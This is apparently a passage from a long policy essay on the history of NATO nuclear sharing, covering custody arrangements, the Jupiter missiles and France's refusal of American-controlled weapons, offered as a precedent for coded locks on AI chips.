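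A host country was supposed to make three agreements with the United States before its forces could have warheads. An agreement for cooperation let the Americans share secret information about the weapons so that allied crews could train, and Congress had 60 days to block it. A stockpile agreement settled who would store, guard, pay for and release the weapons. A technical arrangement between the two countries' armed services covered operating procedures, barracks and access roads. The President also had to authorise the dispersal of the warheads. The Pentagon did not always wait for all the paperwork, and congressional investigators complained in 1960 that some countries had a stockpile agreement but no agreement for cooperation.

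*Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (US Embassy in Rome, 1962) includes Italy's stockpile agreement, signed on January 13, 1962. NATO's commander chose the storage sites with the agreement of Italian and US military authorities. Italy provided the land and external security, moved the weapons within the country, and gave the Americans who supported its units most of their supplies for free. American troops kept custody of the weapons and maintained and assembled them.

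The Atomic Energy Act referred to possession and transfer, but never to "custody". NATO's military headquarters took the word to mean that nobody could get at a weapon without authority except by "an act of force", but did not specify how much force. For slower weapons such as the Honest John, a short-range rocket, the American custodian could keep the arming plug separate from the warhead until an order came. Removing a part from a Jupiter missile would have delayed the launch too long, so American custody of a Jupiter "hung by the thin thread" of one key, as the Pentagon's historians put it.

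The United States found the offer hard to withdraw. In May 1961 its officials listed the weapon systems it had promised to allies and could not cancel without serious political damage. In October 1962 Kennedy ordered officials not to share secret data for training with any country that would not receive the weapons, because a programme was hard to stop once it had begun.

### What each government wanted

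All three governments feared that the United States might stay out of a war in Europe. According to van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, that fear grew after the Soviet satellite launch, which suggested that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities. A President might not risk those cities to defend an ally. American troops and warheads on allied soil made it harder for the United States to stay out, because a Soviet attack would hit them too.

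Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, cared most about this. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, traces the American build-up there: bombs in February 1959, Honest John rockets that May and Jupiter missiles from 1961. The Kennedy administration considered cancelling the Jupiters but went ahead, largely because the Turks objected to cancellation and partly because Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna had gone badly.

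The weapons also brought equipment and training. Turkey's armed forces wanted an "advanced atomic capability", which would have required extensive changes to their aircraft. NATO's commander, General Norstad, preferred one that worked with their existing aircraft. In 1960 the Americans had to take Turkish pilots off nuclear training because their English was too weak. Other allies also wanted a nuclear role. Belgium asked for a storage site for its strike squadrons and the Netherlands asked for one to support an Honest John unit, according to the NATO histories that Unredacted (2013) describes.

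Italy accepted the missiles mainly for status. When the United States proposed withdrawing the Jupiter missiles in early 1963, an unsigned Italian review warned that the country would lose the "current particular status" it had gained by accepting them. The National Security Archive (2023) quotes this review, along with Defence Minister Giulio Andreotti's complaint that withdrawal would be a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear deterrence. Italy had lost the Second World War and was not going to match the standing of Britain and France by other means. Hosting the missiles set it apart from most NATO members.

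West Germany had similar reasons but fewer choices. In 1954 it promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the settlement that let it rearm and join NATO. Its neighbours and the Soviet Union would not tolerate a German bomb. In 1957 and 1958 it held secret talks with France and Italy about making weapons together, but Charles de Gaulle ended them when he returned to power. Van Hooft points out that West Germany also could not accept complete dependence on the United States, because a nuclear war would certainly destroy German territory. American bombs on German aircraft were about as much as it could get. They gave its forces equal standing with its neighbours' and gave it grounds to ask about the plans for a war on its own soil.

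At first, neither the West German nor the Italian government objected to storing the weapons or asked when and how the Americans might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

Hardly any of these benefits depended on being able to fire the weapon. A bomb that Italy could not use without permission still brought American soldiers, modern equipment and a better place in the alliance, and a coded lock did not change that. But a company buys an AI chip to run it, so a lock would threaten the use it paid for.

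### What hosting cost

According to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, NATO unanimously approved putting missiles such as the Jupiter on the continent, but most members then refused to take them because they feared antagonising the Soviet Union and, in many cases, inflaming opposition at home. Only Italy and Turkey accepted, and Turkey agreed to take fifteen missiles.

A base with nuclear weapons is an obvious target, and the Jupiters were especially easy to hit because they stood at fixed sites. Some American officials also thought Turkey was a poor place for them. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, wrote in early 1959 that the missiles would give Turkey a lasting ability to start a general war "in haste or error". He had the same worry about West Germany, which was then another possible site.

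In Paris in December 1957, Italy's defence minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani, discussed public opinion on atomic weapons with his American counterpart. He said the Communists had claimed about a year earlier that there were such weapons in Italy, and because the government had never denied it, people generally believed it. Taviani reasoned that since "nothing has happened", the public had no cause for concern. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Italy* quotes the conversation.

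That approach would not have worked in West Germany. In April 1957 eighteen leading physicists publicly refused to help make or test nuclear weapons, and in 1958 the Social Democrats and trade unions backed a mass campaign against arming German forces with them. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer went ahead anyway. He had won an absolute majority in the September 1957 election, so the protests did not threaten his government.

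The hosts also gave up any chance of using the weapons without American approval. If Soviet troops crossed the Turkish border and the United States hesitated, Turkey could not use the warheads. This was a drawback for any government that had accepted the weapons because it doubted American resolve.

### What hosts received in place of control

By 1961 Italy was asking for a written agreement that the Americans would consult it on how many weapons they stored and would not use them without Italian consent. In July the US State Department (1961) told its embassy in Rome to resist, because no other stockpile agreement had such a clause and other allies would want one if they heard of it. The department also feared that a written understanding would lead to requests for "physical operational control procedures" to make it effective, which might slow NATO's response in an emergency. It instructed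 diplomats to say that Italy already had a real voice through NATO.

The Italians were not persuaded. In a telegram that September to the US State Department (1961), Ambassador Frederick Reinhardt reported their view that no sovereign state could ignore how many such weapons it was storing. Because the Americans had been evasive, the Italians suspected a plan to keep more weapons in Italy than its defence required. Reinhardt thought they had earned better treatment, since they had let weapons in under informal arrangements and had tolerated American nuclear weapons at Aviano air base "without even informal approval". They could also limit the number of weapons by restricting storage space.

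Norstad agreed that the United States could not legitimately refuse the request on use, since the agreement on Italy's Jupiters already contained a consent clause. He would have preferred the word "consultation" to "agreement", but in a separate secret note of January 1962, reproduced by the US Embassy in Rome, the two governments promised that they would decide to use the weapons "only in agreement". The Americans were to arrange the numbers with Italy's military authorities.

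On paper this was a firm commitment between two governments, but it did not say how Italy would give or refuse consent, or how long it had to decide. Either side could ask to review the procedure if NATO adopted new ones. Like the promise Britain relied on for its American bases, the commitment could not physically stop anyone from acting without consent.

Italian pilots could block the use of American nuclear weapons by refusing to fly, which gave Italy a practical veto that did not depend on anyone's good faith. But the veto covered only weapons assigned to Italy's own forces. By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, many of them for American units, which did not need allied pilots.

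The other allies had a looser promise, agreed at Athens in May 1962, that NATO members would consult before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. If the Soviet Union had attacked with little warning, the allies might not have been consulted at all. The alliance kept the details vague on purpose. A clear right to refuse would have given every member a veto and made the threat to the Soviet Union less believable, but explicitly denying members that right would have offended most of them.

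In 1966 NATO announced a Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers would discuss nuclear policy. Artini (2017) lists the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy as permanent members, with three more seats that rotated among other allies. Permanent membership was a gain for West Germany and Italy. The United States had been promoting a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet of ships that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries. That scheme collapsed, and the planning group gave allies a role in discussing nuclear policy instead.

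Ministers in the group could question what a weapon was for and whether it made sense, but they had no vote on firing it. Their discussion of atomic demolition munitions (portable nuclear charges) is an example. At a meeting in Ankara, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested that such charges might block mountain passes in eastern Turkey. The ministers asked NATO's commander to draw up plans for a barrier and to justify any choice of nuclear over conventional explosives. Some allies wanted commanders to have authority in advance to use the charges, but Secretary of State William Rogers recorded in 1969 that the United States had made clear it would not agree. The National Security Archive notes that the United States never put these charges in Turkey, though it isn't clear that the ministers' discussions were the reason.

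### The Jupiters in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, a US attack on Cuba might have led the Soviet Union to retaliate against the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and somebody there might then have fired them. According to the US State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Kennedy wanted to be sure that no Jupiter would be fired without his authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked the missile units with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs opposed any further steps.

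Kennedy raised it again the next day with Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, who eventually gave in and said, "I've got your point, we'll do it again." McGeorge Bundy joked that Nitze should send him the documents to show to "a doubting master". Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent NATO's commander an urgent message, which the History News Network quotes. American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons" if anyone tried to fire the Jupiters without the President's specific authorisation.

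The order applied to American officers as well as allied ones. Kennedy evidently did not want Norstad to use his advance authority to fire on this occasion. For Turkey, the order meant that the American guards might wreck its missiles during a Soviet attack, the event the missiles were meant to deter.

It would also have been hard to carry out, because a handful of Americans would have had to disable Turkish missiles on a Turkish base, perhaps under fire and perhaps against the crew's wishes. If every missile had had a reliable coded lock, the Americans could have prevented a launch by withholding the code. Nobody tried to fire a Jupiter, so the crisis did not show whether the custodians could have disabled the missiles.

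The bargain worked out worse for Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months in return for the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba. The United States did not consult Turkey, and McNamara assured its defence minister, İlhami Sancar, that the United States had refused even to discuss a comparison between the two sets of missiles. Turkey's veto under dual-key control covered only launches, so it could not prevent the United States from trading the missiles away.

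The Americans then had to get Turkey and Italy to agree to the removal without admitting why it was necessary. They called it modernisation and offered patrols in the Mediterranean by submarines carrying Polaris missiles, which were much harder to destroy. Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, accepted this in a meeting with Kennedy in January 1963. Turkey wanted more than patrols. Sancar wanted Turks aboard the submarines, and Foreign Minister Feridun Erkin thought shared control of the new weapon should "imply mixed crews". Erkin said Polaris had a "remoteness which lessens its appeal".

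Washington refused to share the crews, but the National Security Archive describes what it gave instead:

- early delivery of F-104 aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs;
- a part for Turkish and Italian officers in choosing Polaris targets at NATO headquarters;
- a visit by a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir;
- up to $150 million of military equipment for the next year, where officials had planned about $120 million.

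The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on April 24, 1963. Italy and Turkey had given up missiles whose launch they could physically block, in exchange for missiles they could only help to target. İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister in 1963, told parliament in 1970 that his government had later learned that the United States had made a deal with the Soviet Union.

### Greece and Turkey in 1974

Some Americans had worried for years about the weapons in Turkey. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed that the situation during the 1960 Turkish military coup was so unstable that Norstad twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad denied this, saying that officers had only made sure the routine evacuation plans were up to date. The staff had also heard that a Turkish general argued at a cocktail party that NATO should launch a pre-emptive war.

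In July 1974 Greece's military rulers organised a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. The United States had nuclear weapons in both Greece and Turkey. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that the weapons "had been secured". The National Security Archive does not explain how. Electronic locks spread so slowly in Europe that some of these weapons probably still lacked them in 1974. Even if a weapon was locked, either army could have taken it and bargained with it.

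The danger continued after the fighting ended. Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975, and Turkey responded by closing American bases. At a White House meeting that August, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discussed how to avoid a "nasty incident". If Turks got too close to the weapons, the United States would tell their government there had been some "mistake" and then remove the weapons. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the Turks had behaved responsibly, although he said "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably meaning the storage sites.

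Schlesinger's plan depended on Turkish cooperation, since American trucks would have to cross a Turkish base. The weapons also made it riskier to put pressure on Turkey. When Congress stopped aid to punish the country, it made American bombs less safe. Neither host is known to have tried to seize a weapon, perhaps more because of their intentions than because of the safeguards.

### Did sharing keep allies from building their own bombs?

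No NATO country that hosted American weapons went on to build its own bomb. Van Hooft gives much of the credit to American guarantees, including nuclear sharing. West Germany, Italy, Norway, Japan and others had considered or started weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. Once European members had credible assurances, they were willing to go without their own nuclear weapons. Their willingness let the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

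Other scholars put more weight on pressure. Van Hooft cites the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, who argued in 2015 that the United States used coercion to thwart West Germany's nuclear ambitions. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a country that depends on American protection has reason both to feel safe and to fear losing that protection. West Germany, the most important case for the sharing policy, also had no politically feasible way to get its own bomb in the first place.

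Hosting American nuclear weapons didn't always end a government's interest in building its own. In 1966, seven years after the first American bombs reached Turkey, the US embassy heard that a Turkish general, Refik Tulga, and a physics professor, Ömer İnönü, had asked a government mining agency to help develop an atomic bomb. The ambassador was not very worried, because he thought the Turks only wanted to be able to follow if other countries built bombs. The project seems to have gone nowhere. South Korea went further and began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops. American nuclear weapons were already in the country, but the government evidently did not see them as a sufficient substitute for the troops.

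*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, offers limited statistical evidence on whether hosting a nuclear power's weapons protected a country. It compares the risk of military attack or threat between 1950 and 2000 for countries that had a defence pact with a nuclear power, hosted such a power's weapons, or had neither. Countries with a pact were less likely to be attacked or threatened. Hosting weapons made no further detectable difference.

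This result concerns deterrence, but it bears on why sharing might have restrained hosts from building their own weapons. If the shared weapons added little real protection, they must have restrained hosts mainly by making governments feel protected or by giving them status. However, comparing hosts with other allies is difficult because nuclear powers tend to station weapons where they see the most danger. Hosts would already have faced more threats than other allies, which could hide a real protective effect. Studies of proliferation have the same problem, because the United States may have offered weapons to the allies it thought most likely to build their own.

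Sharing probably helped in Italy and West Germany, as part of a package that also included troops, a treaty and a seat in the planning group. The evidence is too thin to say that it would have worked alone.

### Nuclear sharing in 2026

The arrangement has shrunk but still exists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021) named Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the participants and estimated that the United States kept 100 nuclear weapons in Europe. Seven other allies had agreed to support nuclear missions with conventional aircraft. The Nuclear Planning Group now includes every NATO member except France.

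The remaining weapons are B61 bombs, and their military value is debatable. Van Hooft doubts that aircraft could easily get them through Russia's air defences, though the stealthy F-35 should have a better chance. The bombs are also less likely to be used because two governments must approve. Much of what a host country gains from them is political, as it was in 1957.

That makes American reliability the main question, and the past two years have given allies reasons to doubt it. In its 2026 defence strategy, the Trump administration promised to keep protecting Europe with nuclear weapons but left conventional defence to the allies. In the first months of that year, it also threatened to annex Greenland (which belongs to a NATO member), went to war with Iran without notifying its allies, and threatened to leave NATO.

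Some European governments want more American weapons. Poland has repeatedly asked to join the sharing arrangement, and opposition to the weapons in the countries that host them largely faded after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But European governments are also looking for protection that does not need Washington's consent. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and coordinate with several allies under a policy of "forward deterrence". Germany is now discussing deterrence with France and Britain, and many European countries are buying long-range conventional missiles.

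Both reactions make sense for a government that is unsure whether the United States would defend it. American bombs on its territory are still a sign of commitment, and removing them would suggest that the commitment was weakening. But the government cannot use the bombs without American approval, so it also wants weapons that it controls.

Turkey's position is the least settled. In 2019, the National Security Archive reported that about 50 American bombs were at Incirlik air base, at a time when a dispute over Syria had revived old questions about their safety. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons while Turkey was not supposed to, saying, "This I cannot accept." Van Hooft does not expect many countries to rush to build a bomb, which would be difficult to do in secret, but thinks more will make technical preparations in case they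 need one.

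## Why France refused American-controlled weapons on its soil

In June 1959 France told its NATO allies that it would not let the United States store nuclear weapons on French territory. Italy, Turkey and West Germany accepted such weapons for the protection and standing they brought. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a share in deciding on nuclear war anywhere in the world, which the United States would not give him.

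### From the 1958 memorandum to the nine squadrons

The dispute began before de Gaulle became president. In a January 1961 review, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Kohler)*, Kohler recalled that the last governments of the Fourth Republic, which fell in 1958, had used their refusal to admit American warheads to bargain for nuclear information. France had also made the basic decisions about its own bomb in 1955 and 1956.

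In July 1958, soon after returning to power, de Gaulle told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that France would build nuclear weapons and must have custody of any warheads stationed on its soil. On September 17 he sent Eisenhower and Macmillan a memorandum, quoted in *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967), that proposed "a tripartite organization" of the United States, Britain and France. According to Deschamps's *France and NATO*, de Gaulle wanted the three countries to discuss nuclear strategy as equals and the alliance to cover the whole world, and he reserved the right to leave NATO if the other two refused.

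The Americans agreed to informal talks about the Far East and Africa. They also tried to make clear that France would get no veto over American nuclear weapons. Kohler thought they had probably failed to dispel the French "illusion" that Britain already had such a veto.

The British magazine Prospect tells a well-known story from the same year, in which de Gaulle asked General Norstad at a briefing where the American nuclear weapons in France were and what their targets were. Norstad said he could answer only in private. When their staffs had left, he said he could not answer at all, and de Gaulle replied that no French leader would hear such an answer again. Prospect gives no source. The story also fits badly with the Office of the Historian's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Rusk* of June 1966, in which George Ball, the acting secretary of state, reported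 telling the French ambassador that France had never permitted American warheads on its soil. If Ball was right, either the Americans had brought some in without permission or there were none for Norstad to locate. De Gaulle's letters are much better evidence of what he thought.

In March 1959 de Gaulle took the French Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's wartime command. The argument then moved to nine squadrons of American fighter-bombers at three bases near Nancy, in eastern France. Norstad wanted to store nuclear weapons at the bases for them. According to his account in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Prime Minister Michel Debré tried hard to get permission, partly because of the tension over Berlin, and at one point thought he had it. De Gaulle then changed his mind, and when Debré tried again, de Gaulle wrote directly to Eisenhower.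 He complained that he had lost confidence in his own people because they had tried to soften his position.

In his May 25 *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, de Gaulle wrote that France could not accept American nuclear weapons on its territory unless it had "complete and permanent control over them", at least until the three powers had agreed on how to decide their use. On June 11 Norstad told NATO's council that he planned to move the squadrons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the French representative answered that France would grant no storage rights until it was satisfied with its part in worldwide strategic planning. The United States announced the move on July 8.

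Accounts often say that the squadrons went to Britain and West Germany. Norstad's plan was a little more complicated, because German airfields had no room for a permanent increase:

| Squadrons | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Six fighter | France | Britain |
| Three fighter | France | West Germany |
| Three reconnaissance | West Germany | Britain |

France lost nine squadrons, Britain gained nine, and West Germany's total stayed the same. Norstad allowed six months for the move, to keep the atmosphere calm.

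The number of aircraft is less certain. Deschamps gives 200, without a source. A figure of 225 also circulates, which is exactly nine squadrons of 25, so somebody may have multiplied rather than counted. The American and British official papers of 1959 describe the permanent move only in squadrons. (They do mention 54 fighters, but those were aircraft that Norstad was sending forward to Germany for alert duty that summer.)

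The French refusal had nothing to do with coded locks, which Kennedy ordered three years later, in June 1962. France rejected American custody of the weapons and a strategy it had no part in making. A better lock would have strengthened the American control that de Gaulle objected to. Using France to predict how governments will receive locked AI chips therefore requires knowing whether they dislike the lock itself or depending on the country that controls it.

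### A veto was not enough

Eisenhower visited Paris that September. On September 21, *Letter from President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle* suggested "a firm agreement" that neither American nor French forces would use weapons stored in France without the French government's consent. The next two and a half lines of the letter are still secret, so the offer may have included more. Even the published part was a good offer by NATO's standards. Italy spent much of 1961 pressing for a similar promise about the weapons in its stockpile.

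De Gaulle replied politely in October 1959 that he thought some arrangement would be possible once the allies agreed that launching a nuclear war "anywhere in the world" required a joint decision by the United States, Britain and France. He added that a French bomb, which he expected fairly soon, should make matters easier.

Dual-key control over the weapons in France would therefore not have satisfied de Gaulle, because he also wanted a say over American bombers in Nebraska and missiles at sea. Norstad had told Eisenhower in June that de Gaulle really wanted a veto over the Strategic Air Command, and the October letter supports that account.

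### De Gaulle's argument

De Gaulle explained his reasoning in the letters and in a speech on November 3, 1959, to the Centre des hautes études militaires, the senior officers' college in Paris. Chemins de mémoire's *La Vème République et la défense nationale* (2020) quotes the speech's best-known line, that the defence of France must be French. *French Defense Policy* (Ross, 1983) summarises the rest: France would stay loyal to the alliance but would not let others make its life-and-death decisions.

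1. A state cannot leave its survival to another state's decision, however friendly that state is.
2. The alliance tied France to the United States so closely that a nuclear war started by the Americans, or against them, would destroy France at once.
3. The United States might not always be willing to fight for Europe.
4. France could build its own bomb.

De Gaulle therefore concluded that France should have its own nuclear force and a say in allied decisions. Until it had that say, he believed, France should not store weapons it did not control.

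The first premise is the most open to attack. Taken literally, it would rule out depending on any alliance for survival, but de Gaulle wanted to stay in the Atlantic alliance and wrote to Eisenhower that without allies France might one day succumb alone. He said only that France could not "entirely" entrust its life or death to another state. Read that way, the premise requires only that France keep some means of defending itself if its allies fail to act.

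In a letter of November 1959, de Gaulle tactfully assured Eisenhower that he had no doubts about the American government of the day. But France would take a long time to become a nuclear power, and nobody could predict American policy over such a period. The United States had entered the First World War only in 1917, and the Second after the Germans had occupied France for eighteen months. The historian Maurice Vaïsse writes in *France and NATO* (2009) that in private de Gaulle seemed convinced the Americans would never use their bombs, even to defend themselves. Like the governments that hosted American weapons, he doubted that a President would risk American cities for Europe.

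France feared both that the Americans would start a nuclear war and that they would stay out of one. In both cases Washington would be deciding for France, but the two fears called for different remedies. A French bomb was some insurance against an American President who did nothing. It did not help against one who attacked the Soviet Union from bases in Britain, since France would still be destroyed in the war that followed. Only the joint decision-making that de Gaulle had demanded since 1958 would have dealt with that danger.

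Refusing to store the weapons did little to reduce either danger, though it may have removed some targets from French soil. Emrys Hughes, a Labour member of Parliament who opposed the American bases, told the Commons in July that France was now in less danger than Britain (Hansard, 1959). The refusal also gave de Gaulle something to trade, and the French representative used it that way on June 11. Senator Henry Jackson called this "blackmail", according to Time.

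De Gaulle also objected on grounds of morale. He thought a people and its leaders would make less effort if they did not feel responsible for defending their own country. In the November speech he said that if France had to fight a war, it must be France's own war. This was an argument against putting French forces under NATO commanders, and it would have applied even without nuclear weapons.

### The American reply

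American officials gave three main reasons for refusing to hand over nuclear weapons. The first was proliferation. Norstad warned that if the United States gave them away, it would be in trouble around the world. He had asked the Norwegians whether they would recommend sharing nuclear capability with other nations, and after a silence they said no.

Officials also said the law let them share weapons secrets only with an ally that had already shown it could make nuclear weapons, which meant Britain. Time reported that the French asked why the law couldn't be changed. Congress had changed it in 1958, to Britain's benefit. France could qualify for help only after learning to make nuclear weapons without it, which de Gaulle said was forcing the French to discover the secrets themselves "at tremendous cost".

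The legal argument looked weaker after France tested its first bomb on February 13, 1960. That spring the Americans and British again refused, repeatedly, to cooperate on nuclear weapons, as Deschamps notes. In September 1961 U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, testified at the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961). Asked whether the United States still discouraged its allies from building their own nuclear forces, Johnson said the policy had not changed. The law had been a real obstacle, but the U.S. government also did not want France to have a bomb.

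Eisenhower cared most about unified command. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959), he told de Gaulle in Paris that nobody could win a war without it. He asked where American troops would fit in a Europe of separate national armies, and whether they would not have to go home. He promised that the United States would never start a nuclear war without consultation, except when defending against a complete surprise attack, and offered de Gaulle the special communications equipment that Macmillan already had.

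That exception was large, because NATO kept loaded aircraft on alert in case of a complete surprise attack. De Gaulle could hardly regard a telephone link as a share in the decision. But the Americans had a fair objection to his alternative, a three-power directorate. Kohler thought it ignored the recovery of Germany and Italy and the importance of NATO's smaller members, which would have had to accept decisions made jointly with France instead of by the United States alone. By de Gaulle's first premise, Belgium would have had as much reason to object to a French veto as to an American one.

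### Pride or a better alternative

Many Americans attributed France's refusal to pride, but Eisenhower said that on many of these issues Americans would react much as de Gaulle did "if the shoe were on the other foot". Eisenhower, who had known de Gaulle since the war, also told Norstad that de Gaulle merely wanted to make France the first nation of the world, "with himself the first Frenchman".

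The other explanation is that France could refuse because it would soon have its own bomb, unlike Italy, Turkey and West Germany.

France's refusal was partly de Gaulle's own doing. Debré and other officials would probably have let the squadrons have their weapons in the spring of 1959, but de Gaulle stopped them. His pride cannot explain why the Fourth Republic had withheld permission before him, however, and Kohler warned in 1961 that the French position was unlikely to change suddenly when de Gaulle left.

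A government with an alternative to American-controlled weapons does not always refuse them. Britain had its own bombs and still took the Thor missiles, but it got American nuclear cooperation at about the same time, while the United States was refusing that cooperation to France. Both governments could hold out for good terms because they had an alternative, but the United States offered them only to Britain.

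Washington later improved its offer to France. At Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy agreed to supply Macmillan with Polaris missiles, which would carry British warheads on British submarines. The submarines would serve NATO unless Britain's supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy then offered France missiles on similar terms. This should have tempted de Gaulle if he had wanted only equality with Britain, but he turned it down. According to Vaïsse, he refused because he was unwilling to put French defence in American hands through the multilateral force that came with the deal.

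De Gaulle's rejection of the Polaris offer fits a demand for independence better than a desire for status, but the evidence is not conclusive. The British and Americans had settled the terms between themselves before France received the offer, so pride could also have led him to reject it. The offer was also of little immediate use. As de Gaulle pointed out in January 1963, France had neither submarines that could launch Polaris nor thermonuclear warheads to put on it. Its first successful thermonuclear test came in 1968.

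French forces in West Germany are a better test, because France accepted American weapons there. On June 27, 1959, sixteen days after the statement in NATO's council, Washington authorised an offer of Honest John rockets and Nike anti-aircraft missiles for French units. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* lists the conditions that the units be in Germany and committed to NATO, and that their warheads come from the NATO stockpile there. France accepted them on October 8, less than four weeks before de Gaulle's speech about a French defence.

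The two governments signed a stockpile agreement on September 6, 1960. In a second memorandum, Herter told Eisenhower that it was significant that the French had accepted the stockpile, "and therefore US custody". An agreement on training and secret information followed in July 1961, and Congress waived its usual 60-day wait because of the Berlin crisis. Johnson confirmed to the Joint Committee that none of this changed the ban on weapons in France itself.

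USArmyGermany's *576th US Army Artillery Group*, a page that reproduces part of the US Army's official history for 1967, lists 100 Honest John and Nike Hercules warheads for French units in Germany, at six sites including Trier, Saarlouis and Villingen. American detachments held the warheads and French artillerymen had the rockets, as was usual under NATO dual-key control. This arrangement lasted until July 1966, when France withdrew its forces in Germany from NATO command. The Americans began removing the warheads on July 1 and finished by July 5, with the full support of the French units.

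In 1966, France still wanted American tactical nuclear weapons to be available to its forces in wartime, although it had been a nuclear power for six years and de Gaulle had already announced France's withdrawal from NATO's military structure. On June 6, its ambassador, Charles Lucet, asked that the weapons remain available "under the conditions which have existed up to now".

France lived with American custody for years and then asked to keep it, so it can't have found custody intolerable in itself. Simple pride therefore can't explain its decisions. Herter offered two possible reasons why France accepted custody in 1960: it did not want to give up weapons already planned for its army, and it wanted to match the Germans' nuclear capability. The wish to keep up with the Germans is a kind of pride, but here it led France to accept American control.

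The alternatives France had explain the pattern better. France was building its own force to deter an attack on French territory, so it could reject an American substitute. It had no battlefield nuclear weapons of its own until the 1970s, so it accepted American battlefield warheads on American terms. The storage location also mattered. The French apparently justified accepting these warheads by saying that their rule applied only to weapons stored on French soil. This justification was convenient, but it was consistent with de Gaulle's letter of May 1959, which referred to weapons stored on French territory and used from there.

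### What the refusal cost

The immediate military disadvantage to the United States was moderate. Colonel Philip Hooper, who had served at NATO's headquarters, told the Joint Committee that Norstad had considered his forces better placed with the squadrons in France. The aircraft had farther to fly from Britain. But Norstad expected to move them without reducing their effectiveness, and Robert Murphy of the State Department remarked that French "real estate is not always indispensable", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

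The larger loss for NATO came in 1966, when de Gaulle applied the same reasoning to every foreign base. Papers Past's *U.S. Taking Planes Out Of France* reports that the United States had to remove all its military aircraft and about 575,000 tons of war stocks. NATO's headquarters also had to leave the country, and the alliance lost territory in which to fight a war. Vaïsse argues that the alliance also gained, because without French opposition the Americans could strengthen their leadership and get their strategy adopted.

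The main drawback of independence for France was the expense. Time's *Trouble on Mount Olympus* put the cost of the planned nuclear force at $1.3 billion over five years, for 50 medium-range bombers, a few missiles and a nuclear-powered submarine. Critics in parliament complained that this would still leave France far behind the Americans and Russians. It also left less money for the conventional forces that NATO wanted. From July 1966 until France's own tactical nuclear weapons were ready, its army had none.

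De Gaulle never got his three-power directorate, but France eventually got American help with its bomb through secret cooperation that took place after he left office. Tertrais notes in *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that the two governments gave a 1985 agreement legal form by amending the one they had signed in 1961. According to the Atlantic Council, they kept quiet about the cooperation because it was hard to reconcile with American policy against proliferation and with France's claim to nuclear independence.

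## Offering lock technology to the Soviet Union and other nuclear states

After de Gaulle left office, the United States secretly gave France help that included advice on locking its weapons. French scientists described their designs, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, a method called negative guidance. John Morse, a former Pentagon official for NATO affairs, argued in 1971 that the United States should work on weapon safety with its allies at all times and "even with our potential enemies on occasions". *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), a study of why the United States helped some nuclear states and refused others, quotes the remark.

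American efforts to help other nuclear states lock their own weapons are the nearest thing to a precedent for AI chip locks that rivals would share. But a state that got this help fitted any locks to its own weapons and kept the codes, and no PAL has ever given one rival a veto over the other's weapons.

### How Moscow controlled its weapons

Ding says the United States shared basic safety and security methods with the Soviet Union in 1961–1963. That was about when the Americans began using the locks themselves. According to other accounts, the Americans first approached the Soviets in 1971, and the Soviets were not interested. Both may be right if the Americans passed on the idea in the early 1960s and offered practical help later. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote that Moscow relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people".

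At first the Soviet Union could manage without locks because it kept warheads away from the forces that would fire them. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the weapons industry stored the first bombs as components and would have released them to the armed forces only when necessary. In 1958 a directorate of the defence ministry, the 12th GUMO, took over custody. Early missiles stood on duty without their warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons. Units checked the codes in an order to use the weapons against codes they already held, but this only proved that the order was genuine. The Soviet Union did not keep loaded bombers on alert, so it did not have the problem that had led the Americans to build PALs.

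That changed in the second half of the 1960s, when missiles went into silos with their warheads attached and the missile crews took custody of them. Soviet engineers then designed a new command system, aiming to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order until the country's leaders had sent a "preliminary command" to open the channels for it.

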